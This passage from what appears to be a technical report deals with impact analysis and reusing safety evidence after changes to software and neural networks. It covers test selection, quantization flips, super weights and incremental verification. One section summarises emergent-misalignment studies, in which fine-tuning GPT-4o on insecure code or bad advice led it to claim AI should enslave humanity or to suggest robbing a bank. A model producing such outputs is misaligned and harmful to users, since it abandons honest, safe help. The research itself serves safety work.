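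Slices become larger than necessary when a tool cannot work out exactly which memory locations a program reads and writes. If one line writes to entry *i* of a table and another reads entry *j*, the first affects the second only when *i* equals *j*. A tool that cannot rule out that they are equal has to treat the second line as affected. An ordinary slice leaves out the effects that one part of a program has on another by using processor time, so engineers have to analyse these separately.

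### Safe test selection

In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, Rothermel and Harrold (1997) developed a method for choosing which existing tests to rerun. They call a method safe if it selects every existing test that would reveal a fault in the new version. No procedure can always identify exactly those tests, so their method looks for a larger set, the tests that execute changed code.

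Their example is a small procedure that averages the numbers in a file and returns an error if it reads a negative number. It has three tests: t1 uses an empty file and expects 0, t2 uses −1 and expects an error, and t3 uses 1, 2 and 3 and expects 2. A programmer adds an error message and accidentally deletes the statement that counts the numbers.

The method uses a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and arrows to the statements that can run next. A tool has already recorded which arrows each test followed in the old version. The selection then works as follows:

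1. Draw the graphs of both versions and start at the entry of each.
2. Compare the next statement in the two graphs. If the text is the same, move on in both.
3. At a fork, follow every branch.
4. Where the text differs, select all tests that followed that arrow in the old version, and go no further along that path.

The two graphs match until the loop that reads the numbers. The branch that skips the loop matches to the end, so test t1, which takes that branch, runs the same statements as before and its old result still holds. Inside the loop, the branch for negative numbers reaches the new error message, and the other branch reaches the point where the statement is missing, so t2 and t3, respectively, are selected for rerunning. Rerunning t3 should expose the mistake, because the count stays at 0 and the procedure returns its answer for an empty file.

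Rothermel and Harrold proved that the method is safe under three conditions, which Rothermel lists in the slides *Software Verification*. The old version must have passed all its tests. No test may be obsolete, that is, have an input or expected output that is no longer valid under the new specification. Engineers must run the new version under the same conditions as the old one, so that only the code differs.

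The last condition rules out a move to a new processor, for example. The guarantee also covers only existing tests, so it would not have protected Ariane 5, whose tests did not include the new trajectory.

The savings in tests vary widely. On seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, with 132 faulty versions in total, the method selected an average of 55.6 percent of the tests, but for one program it selected 93.6 percent. On a 49,000-line part of an internet game, with five real modified versions and 1,035 tests, it selected 4.8 percent. Rothermel and Harrold had to simulate the selection for this larger program because their tools could analyse only 85 percent of its procedures. They suspected that larger programs generally offer greater savings, but one large program is little evidence for this.

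They also showed that selecting too few tests can miss a fault. For one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests ran through the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. Engineers who ran one of the 4,658 at random would have a 0.064 percent chance of finding it. This is a serious weakness of selecting the smallest set of tests that executes every changed statement, an approach described in NASA's handbook.

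### How engineers do the analysis

Safe test selection needs source code and a record of the path each test takes through it, but safety evidence also includes hazard analyses, requirements and assumptions written in ordinary language. In the survey by de la Vara and colleagues, which received 97 valid responses from 28 countries, assumptions and operating conditions had the least tool support. Of those who answered the question, 68.1 percent analysed changes to them entirely by hand, compared with 56.1 percent for safety cases and 31.5 percent for source code.

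Half of the respondents to a question about difficulties said that tool support was insufficient in most or all of their projects, and 37 percent said the same of trace links. More experienced respondents reported such difficulties only slightly less often. Perhaps more worrying, about 29 percent said that changes to the evidence had affected the safety case in few or none of their projects, and de la Vara and colleagues suspect that many practitioners do not keep safety cases properly up to date. The survey relies on respondents' memory, so it cannot measure how often an analysis missed an effect.

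Developers often have to predict a change's impact before anyone has written the new code. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, describe one version of this task, requirements-driven impact analysis, in which developers use new requirements and the existing system to identify the parts of the software they will need to change. General experience may help less with predictions than expected. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company and found that the most experienced did not predict maintenance problems better than the others. A model with one variable outperformed the maintainers. Experience with the particular application did reduce the number of major unexpected problems, which suggests that a company takes a risk when it moves people off a system they know well.

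Past analyses can partly replace this knowledge. Borg, Wnuk and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, tested the tool ImpRec at a company that makes safety-critical process automation systems. The tool's public repository, *Recommendation System for Change Impact Analysis*, describes a network that links old issue reports to each other and to the items that engineers listed as affected. For a new issue, ImpRec uses text search and this network to recommend documents and other items that the change may affect.

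In a simulation based on 12 years of the company's issue reports, the tool's top ten recommendations contained about 40 percent of the true impact. Two development teams then used the tool in their work, and developers said in interviews that it was valuable. It is useful as a reminder, but an engineer who checked only those ten items would miss more than half of the impact. Because the tool learns from the engineers' reports, it is unlikely to suggest a kind of dependency that they have always overlooked.

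### Impact analysis with language models

Researchers have recently tried to automate more of this work with large language models. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, gave GPT-5 the names of edited parts from 40 code changes in open-source Java projects and asked which other parts would have to change as a result. The model could look up the old code online but had no dependency analysis. They scored its answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of affected parts it found) and precision (the share of its answers that were right). The median score was 0, so for at least half of the changes the model named no affected part correctly. When it was also shown the text of the edits, the median stayed at 0, but the upper quartile rose from 0.22 to 0.4.

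In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, the same researchers (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) did better by combining the two approaches. A conventional tool first listed everything directly connected to the edited code, such as the functions that call it. Three agents based on the model Gemini 2.5 Flash then weighed the evidence for each item, removed unlikely ones and added missing ones. Over 263 changes, recall rose from 23.5 to 33.8 percent and precision from 15.8 to 32.9 percent.

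These are poor results for safety work, but they probably understate what is possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model built for speed and low cost, and the conventional tool followed only direct connections. The researchers also counted a part as affected only if the original developers had edited it because of the change. So flagging a function that behaved differently but needed no edit counted as a false alarm, although a safety engineer would want to retest that function.

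The correct answers were also uncertain. When three of the researchers independently sorted the edits in 100 changes into causes, consequences and unrelated edits, their lists overlapped by an average of 56 percent, and by 51 percent for consequences alone. If experts disagree this much about changes they can see in full, part of the error in any impact analysis arises because it is unclear what counts as an effect of a change.

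Results are better for requirements. ProReFiCIA, the tool described in *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), found 85.7 percent of affected requirements in two datasets, and engineers had to inspect 3.0 percent of all requirements. With added domain knowledge, it found 95.8 percent, and the share to inspect rose to 3.4 percent. At those rates, if a change affected 24 of a system's 1,000 requirements, an engineer would inspect 34 requirements, including 23 of the 24 affected.

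Language models can also recover missing trace links. Most such tools first search for code files that seem relevant to a requirement and then ask a model to judge each one, so they cannot recover links to files that the search missed. According to *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), this limits recall to an average of 59.5 percent on three benchmarks. A model that read the entire repository found substantially more of the true links, but its success depended on how well programmers had named and documented the code. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all these methods reconstruct links after the code is written, and proposes building the links into the code's structure instead.

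### Proving that two versions are equivalent

Engineers can sometimes avoid tracing a change's effects by proving that the new version of a function gives the same output as the old one for every input, which is called regression verification. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, explain why this can be easier than proving a program correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, because the old version serves as the reference. The problem also divides into smaller ones, and the similarity of the two versions usually supplies the facts a tool needs to reason about loops. Still, no tool can settle every case, for the same reason that no tool can find every effect exactly.

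The tool pairs each old function with its new counterpart. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces both with one placeholder, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It can then check the functions that call them without analyzing the pair again. For a loop, it can try to show that if the variables of both versions match at the start of an iteration, they still match at the end.

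Suppose the old door logic is "if the speed is above 5, lock the doors; otherwise release them", and a programmer rewrites it as "if the speed is 5 or less, release the doors; otherwise lock them". The text differs, so Rothermel and Harrold's method selects every test that reaches this line. If speeds are whole numbers, an equivalence proof shows that the doors behave as before. If they are floating-point numbers, the proof fails because an invalid calculation can produce "not a number", a special value that a tester might never think to try. Both comparisons are false for this value, so the old version would release the doors and the new one would lock them.

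In the earlier train controller example, a change to the speed estimator B required 16 tests because the brakes, doors and log all depend on it. If engineers prove the new estimator equivalent to the old one, and the new code stays within its time and memory limits, the 12 old results for those three components remain valid. Strichman's talk, also called *Regression Verification*, distinguishes six notions of input-output equivalence between programs, so engineers also have to check which one a tool has proved.

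If a new version of a program is proved equivalent to the old one, it has the same faults. Engineers also cannot prove equivalence where a developer has deliberately changed what the program does, such as by correcting a formula. They can prove that the functions around the correction are equivalent, but they still have to trace and test the effects of the correction itself.

### A realistic comparison for neural networks

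Engineers keep old evidence on the basis of analyses that can miss effects, so rejecting a neural network merely because nobody can trace the effects of retraining perfectly would be unfair. A fair comparison would take conventional practice as it is, including its missing trace links and manual work. That practice also has safeguards against a faulty analysis, such as partitioning and NASA's rule that engineers repeat safety tests whatever the result of the analysis. Developers of a network can use some of the same safeguards, and they can often rerun every test automatically.

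These studies do not measure how often a missed effect left invalid evidence in a certified system, so it is hard to say how high a standard their results set. Impact analysis is probably more reliable for certified software than for the open-source Java projects, because developers of certified software have to maintain trace links and review each analysis.

A defender of conventional practice can reply that its errors are correctable. If a test fails outside the area the analysis predicted, engineers can follow the code to find how the change caused the failure, add the missing link, and look for similar gaps elsewhere. The Ariane investigators, for example, traced the loss of the rocket to the conversion of one variable. Engineers can also rerun all the tests periodically and count the failures that the analysis did not predict.

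This is a good reply only if someone looks for the errors. In de la Vara's survey, 31 percent of respondents said they lacked a systematic process for impact analysis in most or all of their projects. Even so, engineers working on conventional software who look can usually find a specific path from the change to the failure. Anyone with a neural network's weights can list its dependencies too, but in a typical network they connect almost every weight to every output, so the list gives engineers little help in deciding which old results to check again.

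## What a small weight change does to a neural network

A neural network satisfies the first two premises for keeping old evidence better than most conventional software does, because effects travel only along the connections between units and the weights file records every connection. The other two premises are harder to satisfy. A test usually runs the whole network, so a pass is not evidence about any one part, and a weight change can affect most outputs.

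### A network with two units

Suppose an alarm receives two sensor readings, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. A network with two hidden units calculates:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.2

The alarm sounds if y is positive. For readings of 0.9 and 0.3, h1 is 0.6, h2 is 0.2 and y is 0.4, so the alarm sounds.

Fine-tuning now changes the weight from −2 to −1.9, which raises y by 0.1 × h2. If x1 and x2 add up to 1 or less, h2 is zero and y does not change. These inputs make up half of all possible pairs of readings, and their old test results remain valid. The new weight changes y for every pair in the other half. A tool that worked like Rothermel and Harrold's test selection would pick every test in that half, because each one uses the changed weight.

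Very few decisions change, however. If x1 is 1, the old y is 1.2 − 3·x2, which is positive when x2 is below 0.4. The new y is 1.2 − 2.9·x2, which is positive when x2 is below about 0.414. The decision flips only between those two values, where the alarm used to stay silent and now sounds. It flips for about 0.6 percent of all possible readings. Tracing the dependency cannot show which readings in the selected half flip, and 100 random test inputs would miss all of them more often than not.

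Engineers can narrow down which inputs the change might affect if they have kept the old values of y. Since h2 is never more than 1, the change raises y by at most 0.1. An input with an old y of −0.1 or less therefore still leaves the alarm silent, and an input with a positive old y still sets it off. The alarm's response could change only for inputs with an old y between −0.1 and 0.

| Method | Share of inputs in doubt |
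|---|---|
| Find the inputs that use the changed weight | 50% |
| Compare the old y with the largest possible change | 3.6% |
| Recalculate every output | 0.6%, the actual flips |

Unlike dependency tracing, the second method can justify keeping evidence even when the change reaches an output, by showing that the output had enough margin to absorb it. The FAA used similar reasoning in its example of a gain that stays within a tested band. This requires test records that include the margin, not only "pass" or "fail".

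### A bound on the change in the output

The same reasoning works for a change in any layer of a larger network. The length of a list of numbers here means the square root of the sum of their squares, and the norm of a layer's weights, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply that length. Suppose a network has L layers and fine-tuning adds a change Δ to the weights of layer k.

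1. The earlier layers are the same, so layer k receives the same input a as before.
2. The sums it calculates change by Δ·a, whose length is at most ‖Δ‖ × ‖a‖.
3. Taking max(0, …) never moves two numbers further apart.
4. Each later layer lengthens the difference by at most its own norm.

The output therefore changes by at most

‖W<sub>L</sub>‖ × … × ‖W<sub>k+1</sub>‖ × ‖Δ‖ × ‖a‖.

In the alarm, the change is in the last layer, ‖Δ‖ is 0.1 and ‖a‖ is at most 1, so the output can change by at most 0.1, the limit used above. It changes by the full 0.1 when both readings are 1.

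In deep networks, the bound soon becomes too loose to use because it assumes that every layer stretches the difference as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound allows a difference to grow fourfold, but the two layers together never enlarge it. With thirty such layers, the bound allows growth by a factor of about a billion, when the true factor is at most 1. Verification tools can find tighter bounds over whole regions of inputs, but mainly for small networks. Language models also contain layers that multiply quantities calculated from the input by one another, and a fixed norm does not describe those layers.

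Errors can still build up with depth in practice. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced a language model's weights with values from a statistical formula that predicted most of them fairly well. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Replacing one layer's weights raised perplexity by 16 percent. Replacing those of nine or more layers raised it from about 23 to above 100,000, and the model no longer worked. These errors were much larger than those of a typical fine-tune, but the experiment shows that engineers can't assess each layer's change separately and assume that together they will be harmless.

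### Right answers lost in an update

A new version of a network can score as well as the old one and still fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these failures negative flips. It compares two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 percent.

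In a second comparison, with a smaller network, retraining produced negative flips on 6.44 percent of all the images, although the error rate hardly changed. The old model had classified about 70 percent of the images correctly, and the new model got roughly one in eleven of those wrong. Yan and colleagues then added a training penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. This cut the negative flips to 2.35 percent of images, with almost no loss of accuracy. So developers can train a network to preserve more of its old behaviour, but in these experiments they could not preserve all of it, and they still had to run the tests to find out what they had lost.

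More recent results for language models are similar. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 scored only 0.6 percentage points below Llama 3. But of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly, Llama 3.1 got 277 wrong, or 29 percent, and it made up most of that loss by correctly answering questions that Llama 3 had missed. Llama 3 had answered fewer than a third of all the questions correctly, so some of those 277 correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The losses were smaller on easier material. Qwen 3 got wrong 2.6 percent of the school mathematics problems that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly.

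An impact analysis would have to predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. The old model's confidence in each answer is an obvious clue, and developers have it before they make the change. Sheng and Lu measured how often the old model was less confident in a randomly chosen answer that became wrong than in a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Over five updates, the rate was 74 to 84 percent on the difficult multiple-choice questions but only 44 to 64 percent on one set of programming tasks, where guessing would give 50 percent in either case. No other signal they tried worked for every task and every update.

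Developers can avoid the prediction problem by rerunning all their automated tests, but that replaces the old evidence. They would most like to keep the evidence they can't easily repeat, such as road trials, clinical studies, expert reviews and years of service. If retraining changes the classification of 6 percent of test images, it is hard to argue that the results of the old network's road trial apply to the new one, unless engineers can show that the changes are unrelated to the situations in the trial.

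### Rounding every weight

Compression is a better test of small changes than retraining from scratch, which can change the weights a lot. In quantization, the most common compression method, developers store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which shifts every weight slightly to the nearest available value.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization schemes to several language models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The explanation is again the margin between the probabilities of the best and second-best options. In Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, this margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. A coarse 4-bit scheme changed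 13.2 percent of the wrong answers and 5.0 percent of the right ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became right to keep the total score about the same.

One of the six schemes, which stored each weight in 8 bits and left the rest of the calculation at its original precision, caused almost no flips. A small enough change can therefore leave nearly all of a large network's decisions the same, as it does in the two-unit alarm. Later work supports the explanation. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes a study of 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, in which the rate of flips was related to how far the output probabilities moved. It also cites a finding that quantization harms confidence most where the original model was already unsure.

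This makes it sensible for engineers to retest the answers with the narrowest margins first. The approach works less well when a model writes long answers, because the model chooses each word in turn and one different word can change the words that follow. If every word in a 200-word answer had a one in a thousand chance of changing, about 18 percent of answers would contain a change. Dutta and colleagues found that two of the schemes flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers to mathematics problems requiring multi-step reasoning.

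### Weights that a whole model depends on

Averages over billions of weights can also hide a few that matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that deleting a single weight could destroy a model's ability to generate text. Apple, where the research was done, says that deleting one such weight disables the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, while deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, does little harm. The critical weight is in an early layer and produces a very large number that later layers pass along whatever the input is. This number keeps the model from filling its output with common words such as "the".

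*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Deleting one weight from Mistral-7B lowered its score on four-option science questions from 80 to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, fell less, from 73 to 61 percent, although its ability to predict text collapsed. In five other models, deleting the largest weights had no effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because the researchers chose which weights to delete by size alone, and size is a poor guide.

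Subramanian and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only selected weights. In a smaller OLMo model, training 100 weights that they classed as critical lowered accuracy from 61 percent to 25 percent, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64 percent, though they ran this comparison only once. The number of changed weights is therefore an even worse measure of a change's impact than the number of edited lines, which the FAA told developers not to rely on.

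Hardware faults can also change a network's weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights of a small language model. Most trials did little damage, but a few made the model collapse, and the paper traced some of these collapses to a single bit. Engineers already know how to protect critical data in memory, for instance by storing three copies, as Daniels and colleagues did on the A380.

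For anyone deciding what to retest, these failures are alarming but not very dangerous, because almost any test would reveal a model that produces gibberish. A change that leaves a model fluent and competent while altering its behaviour in a few situations is much easier to miss.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with security holes. Nature published the study in January 2026. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent before fine-tuning. For example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called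 this emergent misalignment.

Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20 percent rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and that the rate over a set of 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 percent. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad effect disappeared.

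Impact analysis starts by identifying what a change concerns. Here it concerns programming, so an engineer would rerun the programming tests, and perhaps the security tests, but would have no reason to reopen the evidence on medical or political questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the problem also occurs outside code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about any one of several subjects, including health, law, money and car maintenance, made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

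A very simple weight change can produce this effect. Developers often fine-tune a model by keeping its original weights fixed and adding an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies a layer. In a rank-one adapter, the simplest kind, the change to each weight is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, 10,240 numbers therefore determine the changes to about 26 million weights. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it by training such an adapter on risky financial advice, and the effect spread to unrelated subjects.

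Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they may not show how often an ordinary update would cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw none after training on correct advice. In their tests with text written by people, it appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum and found broad misalignment with the most downvoted answers and, to a lesser degree, with the most upvoted ones.

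The effect also depends on details that seem irrelevant. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of good advice restored a misaligned model, and that further bad advice did not misalign it again. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-weight model, the security-course version of the insecure code did at least as much harm as the plain version, the opposite of the original finding. These disagreements make emergent misalignment less certain as a general law, but they don't help a developer who wants to keep old evidence, because the length of the training answers or the choice of model can decide whether a change stays within its subject.

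### Networks in separate parts

A developer can try to design a network so that changes spread less, as avionics engineers do with partitioning. The most reliable way is to use conventional code outside the network. Suppose a company leaves a model's weights alone and trains an adapter for questions about invoices, and an ordinary program switches the adapter on only when a request comes from the invoicing system. All other requests still run through the original weights, so the fourth premise holds for them, and their old test results stand if the switch works. For requests from the invoicing system, though, the company has to treat the model as new, even when the question has nothing to do with invoices.

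Sheng and Lu tried the related idea of sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In three trials, the better of two selection methods caught between 29 and 40 percent of the negative flips. Accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, because requests sent back to the old model also lose any improvement in the new one.

Mixture-of-experts language models are modular. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If a developer changes one expert and a test never uses it, the calculation for that test is identical, so its old result is still valid. A tool could record which experts each test uses and select which tests to rerun, much as Rothermel and Harrold did for code.

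The saving disappears quickly as inputs get longer. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and selects 8 of them for each token, evenly and at random. Each expert then processes an average of 1 token in 16. The probability that an input uses a given expert at least once is 48 percent for 10 tokens and 99.8 percent for 100. Real models do not select experts at random, and an expert used only for Portuguese, say, would affect far fewer tests. Other experts affect the model's output as a whole. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative.

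Sparse networks, in which most of the possible connections are missing, offer a similar benefit. If a weight can affect only two of ten outputs, engineers can keep the old results for the other eight, just as they can for the unaffected components of the train controller. But this doesn't help if the network has only one output, such as "signal at red", because every weight that matters affects that output.

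### Targeted edits

A developer can also limit a change through model editing, which calculates the weight change directly instead of training it, for example to replace one fact or remove one unwanted behavior. The edit has a clear purpose and a known location, so it is much more like a change to a line of code. But the model also uses the edited weights for other inputs, and the rank-one adapter shows that a change in one place can have a broad effect. People who edit models normally check for this by testing related and unrelated questions. This is useful, but it is a form of regression testing and leaves the same doubt about untested questions.

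Nadaf's experiments suggest that an edit may also fail to achieve its purpose. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of a misaligned model after training, and each left the misaligned tendency in place. In the clearest case, most of the pattern that the edit had removed reappeared in the model's internal activity. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment and reduced the share of harmful answers from 27.7 percent to zero. However, the model then did not learn the narrow task either. This is one researcher's work on one model, and other kinds of edit may do better.

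### Tracing effects through a model's internal features

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, and some of their work comes close to recovering trace links. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often say what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. The method has four steps:

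1. Run the old and new models on the same prompts and record how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning.
3. Artificially raise each leading feature in the old model and lower it in the new one, and see whether the behaviour changes.
4. Work out what the features that pass this test represent.

The researchers chose 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features and narrowed them to the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Raising one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A more recent method, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject, so that feature changes caused only by the subject cancel out.

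Experiments support each link in the chain from a change, through an identified mechanism, to its effects on unrelated questions. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. The method is therefore better at explaining a known effect than at listing unknown ones, which an impact analysis has to do. Once such a feature is found, developers can check it after every update. Wang and colleagues found that it distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and that it sometimes signalled misalignment before the models' answers did. A developer has good reason to repeat more tests if the feature's activation rises, but the absence of a rise makes only one known kind of damage less likely.

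Other researchers try to predict the effects before fine-tuning, when an impact analysis would be most useful. Nadaf calculated the first step of training and found that it predicted fairly well which test questions would move towards harmful answers over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But most of this accuracy came from how easily the answer to each question shifted under any training, so the forecast was of little use for judging whether a particular set of training data was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions.

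That is good enough to help choose which tests to run first, and conventional tools such as ImpRec also miss much of a change's impact. But an engineer can check ImpRec's suggestions by reading the code, whereas checking a prediction about a neural network requires running the new model.

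## Reusing a safety proof after a network's weights change

A test shows what a network does with one input, while a verification tool can prove that the network meets a requirement for every input in a region. If the weights change after such a proof, the developer will want to know how much of it is still useful. Researchers have studied this mostly on small image classifiers, but a set of networks that help aircraft avoid each other is a clearer first example because their safety properties are simple conditions on a few inputs.

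### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, designed around a very large table of scores for possible manoeuvres. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in much less memory, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

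The inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten safety properties for these networks. One of them concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It applies if:

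- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead;
- the two headings differ by at least 3.10 radians (about 178 degrees);
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Testing 100 values of each input would take ten billion runs and would still leave gaps between the values.

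### Branch and bound

Most tools that can settle such a question use branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. Calculate a range that certainly contains every possible output for the region.
2. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is complete.
3. If it does not, check whether the worst case corresponds to a real input. If so, that input is a counterexample and the property is false.
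4. Otherwise, split the problem into two smaller cases and repeat the steps for each.

The two-unit alarm from the previous section shows why splitting helps. It calculates h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.2. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.3 when x2 is at least 0.5. In that region h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 is at least 0, so y is at most 0.7, which is too loose a bound to prove the limit. But h1 reaches 0.5 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.5, and then h2 is also 0.5 and y is −0.3, so the apparent violation is not real.

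The tool now splits the problem according to whether the first unit is active:

- If x1 is at most x2, h1 is zero and y is at most 0.2.
- If x1 is greater than x2, both readings are at least 0.5. Then h2 is exactly x1 + x2 − 1, so y equals 2.2 − x1 − 3·x2, which is at most 0.2.

Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof takes three analyses, one of the whole region and one of each case. The splits form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the solved cases at the leaves, which are the ends of the branches.

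In the worst case, a tool that splits on units has to consider both states of every unit, or 2<sup>300</sup> cases for an ACAS Xu network. Usually most units do not need splitting. A tool can also split the input region, for example into shorter and longer distances, which works well for networks with few inputs.

### Starting from the old splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the tree from the old proof to verify a changed network. Its tool, IVAN, starts at the old tree's leaves instead of starting again from the root, which was the usual practice at the time. It splits a leaf further only if the analysis there fails.

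Suppose fine-tuning changes the alarm's weight from −2 to −1.9, as in the previous section. The tool starts at the two old leaves. At the first leaf, y is still at most 0.2. At the second, y is now 2.1 − 0.9·x1 − 2.9·x2, which is also at most 0.2. The new proof takes two analyses instead of three.

Skipping the forks can save at most about half of the analyses, because a tree with *n* leaves has *n* − 1 forks. IVAN therefore also removes splits that helped little in the old proof. It scores each split by how much the calculated bound improved on whichever of its two branches improved less. If it needs to split again, it favours the splits that scored well. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, verification takes nine analyses from scratch, five when it starts at the old leaves, and three when an unhelpful split at the root is also removed.

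This procedure is safe because the leaves together cover every input in the region, whatever the weights are, and IVAN analyses every leaf again with the new weights. A badly chosen tree can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false proof. IVAN reuses the plan of the old proof to produce new evidence faster, whereas incremental recertification keeps old evidence. In the same way, a test team might reuse its test scripts but discard the old results.

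The savings depended on how much the weights had changed. Ugare and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu networks and five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 units. A speed-up below 1 in the table means IVAN was slower than starting from scratch.

| Change to the weights | Networks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | ACAS Xu | 9.5 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | ACAS Xu | 3.1 |
| Rounding to 16 bits | Image classifiers | 1.87 to 4.43 |
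| Rounding to 8 bits | Image classifiers | 1.25 to 2.02 |
| Random change of 2 percent | Image classifiers | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random change of 5 percent | Image classifiers | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random change of 10 percent | Image classifiers | 0.57 to 1.05 |

The biggest savings came on hard problems. In one case, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy problems gained little, but they took little time anyway. With random changes of 10 percent, verification took longer with the old tree than without it for four of the five classifiers, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

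Ugare and colleagues argue that even a random 2 percent change to every weight alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does. This is plausible, but the experiments in the table used rounding and random changes, not actual fine-tuning.

In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Olive, a tool that first examines the leaves of the old proof most likely to contain a counterexample. They tested it on 1,445 problems, using 15 networks altered by rounding or removing weights. Olive had a clear advantage over IVAN when the new network violated the property but only matched IVAN when the property held, so it is more useful for rejecting a bad update quickly than for approving a good one.

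*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the sets of unit states that were enough to rule out a counterexample, rather than the whole tree. Many of these sets remained valid after rounding. They were less useful after pruning, which removes weights and can make the units behave differently. The paper acknowledges that the method's overall running time may be unsatisfactory, partly because the method relied on a conventional solver.

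### Dividing a proof between layers

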